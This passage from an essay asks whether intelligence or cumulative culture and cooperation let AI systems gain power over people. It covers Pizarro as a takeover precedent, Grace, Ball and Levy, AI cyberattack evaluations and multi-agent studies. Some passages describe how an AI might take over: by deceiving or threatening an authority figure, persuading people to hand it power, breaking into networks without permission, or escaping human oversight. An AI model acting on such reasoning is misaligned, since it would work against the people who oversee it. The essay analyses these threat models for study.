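Patel argues that intelligence brings more power to groups than to individuals. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave. But Britain had many people like him, which Patel thinks helped it build a global empire. He cites the economist Garett Jones, who argues that a person's IQ is only modestly related to their income, but a country's average IQ is strongly related to its prosperity. Jones says this is because people in more intelligent societies save more, cooperate more and raise each other's productivity.

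Intelligence and income could be more strongly correlated across countries than across individuals even if nobody benefited from having intelligent neighbours. One person's income depends heavily on luck, but good and bad luck largely cancel out in an average over millions of people. Jones therefore needs the stronger claim that an extra point of average IQ raises a country's average income by more than an extra point of IQ raises one person's income.

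The data for that claim are disputed. Many national IQ figures come from compilations by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who used small or unrepresentative samples for some countries. In his first collection with Tatu Vanhanen, in 2002, he had test results for only 81 countries and estimated the rest from their neighbours. International school tests are better evidence, but wealth also pays for schools, food and medical care that raise scores, so intelligence may be partly a result of prosperity.

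Patel's general point does not depend on these figures. Trevithick's engine made Britain more powerful because other people could build, improve and sell such engines, which is how cumulative culture works. This is also why an inventor can change the world yet have almost no say in what happens to it. Patel applies the same idea to AI and expects automated firms, rather than a single brilliant system, to outcompete everyone else.

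### How wide the human range is

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that their claim was never about the small differences between people. This assumes that people differ much less in intelligence than species do. If so, a weak relationship between intelligence and power among people is little evidence of what a much larger difference in intelligence would do.

The reply is statistically sound. Suppose a person's power is the sum of their intelligence, with a standard deviation of 1, and everything else, such as luck and family, with a standard deviation of 3. Intelligence then accounts for only a tenth of the variation in power. A person two points above average in intelligence gains two points of power, which ordinary bad luck can cancel. But a mind 30 points above average gains 30, and almost nobody else would be lucky enough to match that.

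The example assumes, however, that each extra point of intelligence keeps adding the same amount of power. The benefit seems to shrink at the top in the Swedish earnings data and grow in the Finnish data, and both cover differences far smaller than the one in the example. Lewontin's warning about moving a factor outside the range studied therefore applies to both sides of the argument. The correlations among people are weak, but even strong ones would not show how powerful a superintelligence would be. It is also unclear what a difference of 30 standard deviations would mean, because IQ scores only rank people against each other.

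Grace answers that people differ much more on some tasks, and uses chess as her example. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much against them. Grace puts the best players about 2,000 points above the worst. The distance from random moves to amateur play is between 400 and 2,800 points, according to guesses on a chess website. If her worst players are typical amateurs, the human range covers about 40 to 80 per cent of the distance from random moves to the world champion. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

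But chess ratings measure practice and knowledge passed down from earlier players as well as intelligence. A genius who has never learned the rules would play no better than a beginner, and champions study openings that others worked out over centuries. People can seem to differ little in a skill that almost everyone practises. Nearly every adult speaks a language fluently, for example, while no ape does. Gaining power is probably more like chess than speech, since politicians and executives differ widely in skill and often practise for decades. If so, people differ enough in ability for comparisons between them to show something about how it affects power, but much of that ability comes from experience.

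Computers took forty years to cross the human range in chess, but this is weaker evidence because it reflects how fast people improved hardware and programs. In 2017 the program AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play in less than a day of training.

### Pizarro and the Inca

In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro reached Cajamarca, in the highlands of Peru, with 168 men. The Inca emperor Atahualpa was camped nearby with an army of tens of thousands. Pizarro invited him to the town square, where he arrived with several thousand attendants who had few weapons or none. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, killed a great many of them and captured Atahualpa. By Spanish accounts, no Spaniard died. They held him for eight months while his subjects filled a room with gold to ransom him, then executed him anyway, and in November 1533 they entered the capital, Cuzco.

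There is no good reason to think that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Inca, who governed millions of people with a network of roads and storehouses. LeCun's side can therefore cite Peru as a case of one group gaining enormous power over another without being smarter. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo draws a different lesson in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), which also discusses Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He argues that small groups with technological and strategic advantages took over much larger societies within a few years. He was partly answering people who thought that an AI could take over the world only if it first had more power than everyone else combined.

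Why Pizarro won determines what either side can infer from his victory. The Spaniards had steel swords, armour and horses, while the Inca fought mainly with clubs and slings and had no animals to ride. These advantages were greatest on open ground against people who had never seen cavalry. When the Inca rebelled in 1536, they trapped several Spanish columns in mountain gorges and crushed them with boulders. None of Pizarro's men had invented steel or tamed the horse, so their advantages are evidence for the power of cumulative culture. Kokotajlo's side can reply that a more intelligent AI might invent weapons of its own, but we can't judge from Peru how likely that is.

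The Spaniards also had useful information from earlier conquests. Pizarro could not read, but he knew that Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor prisoner about twelve years earlier, and Spaniards had been conquering peoples in the Caribbean and Central America for decades. Atahualpa had apparently heard nothing of this and badly underestimated the strangers. The ambush required planning, but it followed a method that had already worked elsewhere. This also supports the cultural explanation. It is not reassuring about AI, though, because AI systems have read a great deal about people, and people understand much less about AI systems.

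One of Kokotajlo's critics attributed the conquests mainly to disease. The critic quoted a description of people dying "in heaps", which comes from Mexico, where smallpox struck in 1520 during the war with Cortés. In Peru, an epidemic in the 1520s probably killed Atahualpa's father and his father's chosen heir, though historians disagree about whether it was smallpox. Atahualpa's army at Cajamarca was still large, so disease at first helped Pizarro mainly by leaving no clear successor to the throne. Later epidemics killed much of the population and made resistance harder. The epidemics didn't result from anyone's intelligence or planning, and to that extent they weaken Peru as a precedent for either side.

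The open throne led to a civil war, which Atahualpa had only just won against his half-brother Huáscar. Many of Huáscar's supporters welcomed the Spaniards for capturing their enemy. Kokotajlo accepted that such disarray was important and added the qualification to his essay, but he thinks such conditions are common. In his view, the important condition was that the invaders could find local factions willing to help them overthrow the main power.

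The figure of 168 is misleading because other Spaniards soon joined Pizarro, and peoples who resented Inca rule, such as the Cañari and the Huanca, supplied food, porters and thousands of fighters. Kokotajlo himself says that 98 per cent of Cortés's army in Mexico were native allies. Of the five factors, the allies give Patel the most support, because Pizarro could not have held Peru without the cooperation of large numbers of people. Another critic pointed out that a modern force much smaller than Pizarro's could defeat the Inca army, yet no single soldier today could take over even a small city. Anyone planning a coup has to persuade much of the army to join, and many attempts fail because the plotters cannot coordinate or trust each other.

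But Pizarro did not need the lasting trust that Patel emphasises. His allies had their own reasons to fight, and many of them later lost their independence to Spain. He also used Atahualpa's authority by holding him prisoner. People still followed Atahualpa's orders, and his generals did not attack. An AI that could deceive or threaten one person with great authority might likewise gain power without many people choosing to trust it. This might not take superhuman intelligence, since Pizarro did it with a trap and some luck.

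Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI, though they may be suggestive. After reading more of the history, he said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that his overall opinion had not changed. But he chose three successes, and other expeditions with similar advantages failed. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's cavalry captains at Cajamarca, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, steel weapons and more than 200 horses. He found many separate chiefdoms but no emperor whose capture would give him control of a whole country. De Soto died in 1542, and the following year about half of his men escaped to Mexico without conquering anything.

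## One AI system more intelligent than any person

Pizarro and Atahualpa had the same kind of brain, so the conquest of Peru can't show how a more intelligent kind of mind would fare against humans. An AI system that could outthink every living person would be a new case. But it would face billions of people at once, and they share knowledge, tools and institutions.

### Outdoing a person and outdoing a society

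One argument about an AI system more intelligent than any person starts with Grace's story of Alice and Bob, in which Bob, an average modern American, is far more powerful than Alice, a Stone Age genius, because of the society he lives in. The argument then compares people within today's society, where geniuses live much as others do because everyone buys from the same stock of technology. Someone twice as intelligent as anyone else might earn more and buy more technology, but it would not be twice as good, because no individual adds much to the stock.

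The last step is about making something new. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his speed of thought, working on it. Grace thinks a few people may have halved the work the project needed, but suspects that they mostly ran things and did little of the science. If a hundred thousand people can produce a new weapon in a few years, we shouldn't expect a system somewhat more intelligent than one person to produce a better one, because that expectation would be "off by a factor of about a hundred thousand".

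Suppose the project needed 100,000 people for three years, and an AI could do the work of 100 people. Working alone, the AI would need 3,000 years. If it joined the 100,000 people and the work divided perfectly, they would finish about one day sooner.

This calculation treats all work alike, so it overstates how much thinking the AI would have to do. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories, and about nine-tenths of the money went to those factories and to producing uranium and plutonium. An AI that replaced the physicists would not have had to match the thinking of a hundred thousand people, but it would still have needed the factories.

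Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, which would put them in a stronger position than a comparison of individual intelligence suggests. An AI can read much of what humanity has written down, so it starts with Bob's knowledge rather than Alice's. People also learn by copying habits and by using objects whose design contains other people's ideas. A factory owner, for example, benefits from the ideas of the engineers who designed the factory without being able to explain them. Grace expects AI systems to learn in these ways too, if people give them the same opportunities.

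AI systems may lack social position, however. A person's power depends heavily on whether others employ them, pay them, listen to them or elect them, and people can refuse an AI all of these. If the money an AI earns goes to its owners, the AI can't save it. Grace therefore expects moderately superhuman systems to work within the economy, with no more reason than an ordinary household to build a private science. But she notes that a system might get around these limits by writing advertisements that serve its own aims while still selling the product.

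### A child raised by Aristotle

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, expects humans to build machines more intelligent than themselves, probably within a decade, but he doubts that any of them could take over the world. In his 2026 essay *2023*, Ball defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, so a more intelligent mind finds better patterns or needs less data to find them. He distinguishes intelligence from knowledge, writing that Aristotle was surely more intelligent than Ball himself but would do worse in a modern biology exam.

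Ball then imagines a newborn who will grow up to have an IQ of 300, 500 or even 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece. He strongly doubts that this child would invent all of modern science within a few decades, because "first principles do not have unbounded explanatory power". He contrasts this with a claim he attributes to Yudkowsky, that a superintelligence could infer the theory of relativity from a few frames of film of a falling apple.

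Ball also imagines a dry planet that is about to gain an atmosphere and rain. Someone gives a superintelligence a map of the planet and asks exactly where the rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. Ball thinks no calculation could produce the answer faster than the rivers and lakes would form. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball argues that it limits what anyone can predict about cells, ecosystems and economies. People learn about such systems mainly by trying things, in experiments or in new businesses, which takes time and often money.

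The Aristotle example answers the claim about the apple well, but it is a weaker answer to worries about actual AI, because AI systems' training includes the results of centuries of experiments. We therefore need to know how much a very intelligent mind could add to those results by thinking alone. It could probably add something. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that two groups of medical papers, which did not cite each other, together suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that restricts blood flow to the fingers. He found the connection without a laboratory, though doctors still had to test it on patients.

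*Limits to Learning*, a forum essay that draws on Henrich, gives data an even larger role. It asks whether readers would prefer immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years or an IQ of 200. Many people would take the papers, but that choice does not show that data are worth more than intelligence, because the papers would contain fifty years of other people's reasoning as well as their observations.

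Ball's best point is about unpublished knowledge. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has secrets that Taiwanese law protects. It also has knowledge that no single employee holds, because that knowledge exists only in how thousands of people work together. This is close to what Henrich and Muthukrishna mean by a collective brain. An AI that had read everything in print about chips might be like Franklin's officers, who knew a great deal but not how to live off sea ice. But an AI working inside TSMC could read more of the company's records than any employee, and might learn things about its factories that the staff don't know.

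### Whether AI would need to be all-powerful

One critic of Ball replied that an AI could defeat humanity without being able to know or do everything, because it would only have to be better than us. People have built empires and destroyed whole species without being able to predict the exact course of a future river. Another critic pointed out that if the unpredictability of complex systems ruled out human extinction, humans could never cause their own extinction either, which is hard to believe.

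These objections are correct that an AI in a conflict with people would only have to predict events better than they do, and people are not very good at it. But Ball also lists capital, hidden knowledge and human oversight as obstacles, and says his confidence comes from the combination. The objections show that one obstacle is not absolute, but not how a system would overcome all of them.

The first critic also compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should ask whether it could kill them in a year, not whether it could today. Similarly, the critic argues, we should imagine AI after it has taken over most jobs, with a billion robots and a role in running armies, laboratories and the media. Ball himself imagines a future model so embedded in American infrastructure that people can hardly picture life without it.

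AI could plausibly become dangerous this way, but by then people would have supplied the robots, given AI access to the laboratories and come to depend on it, so this would not be a contest between one clever system and society. Ball's argument is fairly strong against a system that suddenly seizes power in a world like today's, but much weaker against one that gains power over decades because people keep giving it more to do.

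### People who have AI too

Grace also questions whether we should compare AI with people who lack AI tools. An independent AI artist would have been far faster than any human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using an image generator in late 2022. If people always have recent AI tools, an independent system may never be far ahead of them at important tasks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They credit people's growing control over their surroundings to knowledge and tools, not biology, and count AI as one of those tools. On this view, an AI system should be compared with people who have AI. Ball thinks they are mainly arguing against the idea that AI is like a new species whose arrival would change the world before anyone could influence it.

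Grace gives three advantages that an independent system might keep over a person with tools. First, there may be no tool that does the same job. Second, the system can consider the final goal at every stage, while a tool that does one part of the work cannot. Third, the system doesn't have to stop to operate a tool. She thinks this last advantage matters mostly for quick, minor decisions. Someone who can multiply in their head may spend less on groceries, but anyone buying a house can take a minute to use a calculator. In a fast-changing conflict, though, a person might not have time to use a tool.

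A reader of Grace's essay objected that if AI is better than a person, a pair of AI systems will beat a person paired with an AI. The history of chess supports this objection. For some years after computers beat the world champion, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer playing alone, but today a human partner adds almost nothing. Tools may therefore keep people competitive only for a while as AI improves.

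Outside games such as chess, however, people also contribute the authority to act. A company director who uses AI to plan a takeover has the legal right to sign the contract. An independent AI could write a better plan and still have nobody to carry it out. If this authority is the main human advantage, people could keep it even if they became worse at the intellectual work, as long as they didn't sign whatever the AI recommended.

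### Capability that keeps rising

Grace's essay is mainly about systems somewhat more capable than the best person. Another reply, from 2022, accepts that such a system might be harmless but argues that developers will build much more capable ones, because people want things that all of humanity can't yet achieve, such as preventing every disease. Competition will also push developers to improve their systems. For example, an AI that places advertisements well enough to win an election will no longer be good enough once the other party has one too. The reply concludes that some system would eventually be able to overpower humanity.

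A gap of a factor of a hundred thousand closes quickly if growth is exponential. A system's output would grow by that factor in under 17 years if it doubled every year, and in under six years if it doubled every four months.

Grace offers corporations as a counterexample. A large company can do things that no individual can, and its aims differ from those of most people. Yet companies do not rule humanity, and societies can mostly control the problems they cause. According to the 2022 reply, a company's abilities can't grow in the way AI's can, because it consists of a limited number of people who coordinate imperfectly. That is a real difference, but the example still shows that an organisation can surpass any one person without surpassing everyone together.

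The level of capability an AI would need to take over may also rise as AI improves. One participant in the discussion of the reply argued that an AI able to take over the world of 2022 might not be able to take over a later one, in which people had more experience of controlling AI and used some systems to watch others. Whether a system ever reached the level needed would depend on how fast AI improved compared with the defences, and on whether the systems keeping watch stayed on the human side. This dispute therefore depends partly on the earlier one about sudden leaps, because a system that improved greatly in a few weeks would face roughly the same society at the end as at the beginning.

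### The best mind and the total labour

In a note to her essay, Grace identifies an exception to her argument. Suppose mathematical problems have levels of difficulty, and several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10. Then humanity as a whole can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of society at this task.

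Suppose *n* people have abilities *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₙ. At one extreme, success depends on the best mind, and the group can achieve max(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ). At the other, it depends on total labour, and the group can achieve *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ. If there are 100,000 people with an average ability of 5, and the best of them has 9, an AI needs an ability above 9 to beat the group at the first kind of task, but above 500,000 at the second.

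Population size matters even when a task depends only on the ability of the best person. In Henrich's model, the best of *N* people is *β* ln *N* above the average. If one population is a thousand times as large as another, its best member is therefore better by 6.9*β*, while its supply of labour is a thousand times as large. This would explain why a single AI system could overtake humanity much sooner at proving theorems than at building cities.

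Real tasks usually depend on both individual ability and cooperation. Mathematicians build on each other's partial results, so a group can sometimes solve what none of its members could. Grace adds that the number of people working on a problem matters. A system that does the work of 50 people would transform a field with 20 researchers but barely affect one with 50,000.

To outperform people, an AI also needs a task that leaves room for improvement. No AI will beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. Weather is chaotic, so Grace doubts that AI can forecast it much further ahead than people can. She thinks competitive tasks leave more room, because an AI only has to do better than its opponent.

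### The 3-SAT algorithm

A result from October 2026 belongs close to the best-mind end. It concerns a problem called 3-SAT, which can be explained with a guest list. A host has a set of conditions, each naming three people, such as "Priya comes, or Tom comes, or Lena stays away", and must find out whether any guest list satisfies them all. With *n* possible guests there are 2^*n* lists. The best earlier methods avoided checking every list but still took about 1.3^*n* steps, so each extra guest multiplied the work by about 1.3.

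The Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, was that the time needed in the worst case is exponential, so no method could bring the factor for each extra guest all the way down to 1. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, as √*n* does, for example, so the average factor per guest approaches 1 as the number of guests grows. The algorithm can also count the guest lists that satisfy the conditions, which is a harder problem.

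An unreleased research version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and Anthropic produced a version of the proof that a computer can check. Around the same time, an OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis, and its proof also passed a computer check.

By Grace's measure, this looks like a level 10 problem. Specialists had known of the hypothesis for about 25 years, and none had refuted it. But most of them believed it, so probably few people had spent long trying to refute it. The model did better than everyone who had tried, but we can't tell whether other people could have refuted it if they had tried.

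The model also relied on human culture. The 3-SAT paper lists 92 references, from Stephen Cook's founding work of 1971 to research published in 2026. The discovery may not have depended on every reference, but Alice could not even have stated the problem. The result supports Grace's guess that AI can make excellent use of what people have written.

It also took a lot of work. The model produced 14 million tokens (pieces of text usually a little shorter than a word), which would be roughly ten million words of ordinary English. A person writing 2,000 words a day would need almost 14 years to write that much. Because one AI system can supply a great deal of labour as well as ability, the two kinds of task are harder to distinguish for AI than for people.

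Mathematics also suits AI because failed attempts do little harm, whereas an engineer can't build hundreds of bridges that collapse before getting one right. *Limits to Learning* explains that the Go program AlphaGo Zero overtook centuries of human experience in days because it could play against itself and produce almost unlimited data. Mathematical ideas are also easy to test. Anthropic reported that Claude tried 650 ideas in work on the Riemann zeta function, and none of them worked. Claude then spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks, and found a new bound. AI has since gone well beyond that work.

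AI has also beaten some of the best individual minds on smaller problems. Donald Knuth, one of the most respected living computer scientists, wrote in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

None of this gives an AI much power by itself. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the best version of OpenAI's algorithm saves no time, because it tries every possibility, unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. The discovery changes what people know about computation, but OpenAI's version will not solve any practical problem faster.

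### The simulated company network

Breaking into a well-defended company network is closer to the other kind of task. It usually takes a team of specialists, because there are many machines to examine and many steps to complete. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier version, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and the next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

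By December two OpenAI models could pass a much harder test. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security and no route deliberately left open. Both models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

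Grace's factor of a hundred thousand therefore doesn't protect a small group of people. To do a team's work, a system only has to do as much as ten or twenty people, and in this case it did so in an afternoon. Cooperating gives those people no advantage if one system can do all of their jobs.

But Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the testers had turned off its cyber safeguards. Real defenders might notice an attack, disconnect machines and ask other organisations for help, and they can also use AI. The test therefore measured an AI's skill against a system people had built, without the people who would respond to an attack.

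Results on real software are impressive but less complete. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges and 39 per cent of hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. British officials still took the simulated result seriously. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

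### Experiments, factories and permission

Work on mathematics or a simulated network can be done entirely inside a computer, but many other tasks require waiting for things outside it. If a drug takes ten years to develop, two for working out what to make and eight for testing it on animals and people, an AI that does all the thinking instantly saves two years. A trial to find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, and running a thousand such trials at once does not shorten any of them.

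AI could reduce the number of trials by choosing better drugs to test. Ball supports automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel, because he expects AI to make many more good predictions than people can currently check. These laboratories would help most where each experiment is short and cheap, as in much of chemistry, and less in studying ageing or the effects of a new law on an economy.

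Such a system would also be limited by its need for large chip factories, which take years to build and use machines that only a few companies know how to make. A system that exterminated people before it could build those machines itself would destroy its supply of chips. One reader of Ball's essay argued that an AI takeover would be unlikely until then, since AI would need people to keep its hardware running. The same reader expected AI to build the machines eventually, because humans already do and the work doesn't require superhuman powers of prediction.

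The need for permission is a less physical limit, and intelligence might get around some of it. A system that can break into networks can gain some access without permission, so Grace's argument about rights and access is weaker where a password is the only barrier. The argument is stronger where a person has to act, because a bank can reverse a transfer, a soldier can refuse an order, and a regulator can reject a drug even if the application is brilliant.

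An AI could try to change these people's minds instead. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems own no property and cannot vote, but are very persuasive speakers. In this future, they describe themselves as an oppressed minority, and there is a constant risk that people will believe them and willingly hand over power.

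## Many AI systems working together

AI systems can form groups too. If human power comes from large groups and inherited knowledge, AI systems might gain power in the same way, even if none of them were much more intelligent than a person. The importance of cooperation is therefore a reason to worry less about AI only if AI systems are worse than people at working together and learning from each other, but in several respects they have clear advantages over people.

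### Copies, memories and weights

A company that needs a thousand more AI programmers can run a thousand copies of one it already has, if it can pay for the computers, whereas a hospital system that needs a thousand more surgeons has to wait a decade or more for people to train. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Copying that file involves almost none of the copying loss (*α*) in Henrich's model of human teaching, so a single copy is enough to preserve a skill.

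AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, can also share memories. An agent works from a written record of what it has read and done, and it can give another agent the whole record. A developer can also duplicate an agent halfway through a job, so both copies remember the first half. People, by contrast, have to describe what they know, and they never put much of their skill into words. An agent that receives a record still has to process it, and models tend to use long texts less well than short ones. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) notes that telling another agent about a task takes about as much work as doing it.

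Sharing weights has no close human counterpart. When a developer trains a model in a new skill, every copy can have it the same day. But copies don't combine what they learn in use unless somebody collects their experience and trains the model on it.

A new model also starts with much of humanity's written knowledge, while a person spends twenty years at home and in school acquiring far less. Grace expected AI systems to coordinate better than people, partly for reasons like these. One reader of Patel's essay went further and argued that a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and share its memories and weights.

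### Levy's argument from culture

Levy used the deaths of Burke and Wills as evidence for culture while asking whether people should fear the *singularity*, an explosive growth in machine intelligence. He thinks machines could well become far more intelligent than people this century, but that it may take much longer for people's fate to depend on machines the way the fate of gorillas depends on people.

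Levy thinks people confuse these two events because they believe in the "Martian model", which he names after the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity. On this model, human success comes from ingenuity, so more ingenuity would bring more success. Levy replies that the problems people can solve with their brains alone are not much more impressive than those gorillas or baboons can solve. This seems too strong, given how much faster children learned than chimpanzees in the experiments on information capacity. But his argument requires only the weaker claim that intelligence can achieve a limited amount without culture.

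Levy considers two ways a machine might still succeed by intelligence alone. The first is that it might lack the faults that culture corrects in people. Scientists, for example, look for evidence that supports their own theories, but their rivals look for evidence against those theories, so science as a whole is less biased than individual scientists. An unbiased machine might not need rivals. Levy answers that any mind needs shortcuts, because even someone choosing a restaurant could consider an unlimited number of things. He adds that stubborn advocates may examine a question more thoroughly than neutral investigators would.

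The other way requires the world to stop changing. A machine could then absorb everything people have learned, and its greater intelligence would decide the contest because nobody would need new knowledge. Levy thinks this is very unlikely, because AI speeds up change and a machine would need the power it was seeking before it could stop the world from changing.

Levy sees no obstacle in principle to AI acquiring a culture of its own. Machines might even improve on human culture, for example by adjusting whom they copy or by testing new customs in simulations. He accepts that such machines could surpass today's people, but he doesn't expect them to eliminate or marginalise us. Groups reason better when their members hold different views, whereas like-minded groups tend to become more extreme. Machines would therefore benefit from the diversity people already supply, and so would have a reason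 to keep people alive, in good enough conditions to investigate questions that interest the machines. People might also keep up by adopting the machines' inventions, since inventions often spread even between rivals.

The last step is the weakest, and Levy partly admits this. He says simulating diversity might serve AI better than preserving real people. His only reply is that using existing diversity may be more efficient. That could be true while simulation is difficult but stop being true once it gets easier.

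His argument also doesn't show how many people AI would want to keep. Suppose an AI's forecasts have an average squared error of 1 and each person's have 10, and that people's errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each other and none with the AI's. The average forecast of a very large crowd then has a squared error of 10 × 0.2 = 2. The best weighted combination of the AI's forecast and the crowd's has an error of 1/(1 + 1/2), or about 0.67, so consulting people removes a third of the AI's error. But 100 people would remove almost as much. If each person's squared error were 100, even an unlimited crowd would remove only about 5 per cent. Levy himself says human culture will be more valuable to AI if people do not fall too far behind.

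A hundred people cut off from the rest of society might soon lose much of their diversity, just as small populations can lose skills. AI might therefore have to preserve a whole society to keep the benefits of that diversity. But needing to preserve a society would not be a reason to let it govern itself.

### How much AI systems differ

AI systems so far differ from each other less than people do, which makes human diversity more useful to them than it would otherwise be. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas among people it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

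If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the squared error of their average forecast is *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster. Averaging therefore reduces the squared error to 47 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2, but only to 85 per cent for three models with a correlation of 0.77. Adding more such models could not reduce it below 77 per cent. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more correlated, as were those of models from the same developer.

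Copies of one model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a game at the same time, 18 of them chose the same name for their version of the code. In another experiment, agents had to share a computer system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by sending requests constantly. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. In a group of people, a few might have done the same, but probably not everyone at once.

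Discussion can make agents still more alike. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave agents different roles in writing code, judging job applicants and reviewing scientific papers in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. After five rounds, the agents' scores usually varied about half as much as at the start, or less. In the coding task, teamwork reduced security flaws by up to half overall, but certain flaws became more common in code the reviewers considered ready to use. In the hiring task, the researchers instructed one agent to follow stereotypes for two rounds. The other agents adopted its bias and kept it after the researchers removed the instruction. Using models from different developers did not prevent these problems.

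Ann, Liu and Tan (2026), in *The Interaction Tax*, found more benefit in mixing models, at least while the agents worked apart. They gave 11 optimisation problems, such as packing circles into a space, to teams of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini models. Each model was best at some problem, and every single-model team scored zero on at least one, while the mixed team never scored zero. But once agents read each other's full solutions, their next attempts became more alike within one round, and debate made the mixed teams worse. Letting agents work independently and then choosing the best answer preserved their differences. However, much of the measured benefit of mixing came from one problem and disappeared when that problem was excluded.

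These results support Levy's claim that diversity would be valuable to AI, but they suggest a way to get it without people. Developers could train models on different data and keep them apart while they look for solutions. Adding randomness is not enough, since Ganesh and colleagues found that it changed the agents' answers but the answers still converged. No one has shown how much real disagreement developers could produce if they tried.

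### One agent or a team at the same cost

A thousand copies of an AI system will usually do more work than one, but they also use a thousand times as much computing power. To find out whether cooperation itself helps, researchers have to compare a team with a single agent that has the same total resources.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with multi-agent systems on questions that require several facts in sequence. The study limited the total amount of text the models could produce while thinking. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every limit except one so low that the models could hardly reason at all.

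Their explanation is that messages lose information. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the first agent has read, and *M* the message it writes from *C* for a colleague. Then

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. An agent that has *C* could always write the message itself and then reason as its colleague would, so it should never need to do worse. But this assumes that the agent can use everything it has read. If it gets lost in a long text, a colleague with a good summary may do better.

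*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models and equal computing budgets. The ranges below cover the different kinds of team.

| Task | Success of teams relative to one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 to +81% |
| Web research | −35 to +9% |
| Office work | −11 to +6% |
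| Work on a computer's command line | −19 to +2% |
| Fixing software | −15 to −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −70 to −39% |

Financial analysis suits teams because agents can look into different sources at the same time. In one of the *Minecraft* tasks, a single agent made a wall in three steps. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check the materials, which all the agents could already see. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so cooperation would probably help less on the same tasks now, but people may give teams harder ones.

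Adding agents can reduce accuracy as well as waste effort. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on reasoning tasks fell sharply once teams of copies of the same model grew beyond their best size. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested debates among ten agents built on small models. On difficult arithmetic problems, a team that mixed two models got 34 per cent right, while a team that used only the better model got 59 per cent.

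Dividing the work is much more useful when a task is very long. An agent that gets each step right 99.99 per cent of the time has almost no chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. Yet *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a system that completed a million-step task without errors, because its designers split the task into single steps.

In Anthropic's own comparison, which was closer to real work, a team of 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. The team found 266 while producing 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned a particular part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the flaws the team found were in code the independent agents had not been told to search, and excluding those, the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The team also made its own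 tools and began to specialise, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future.

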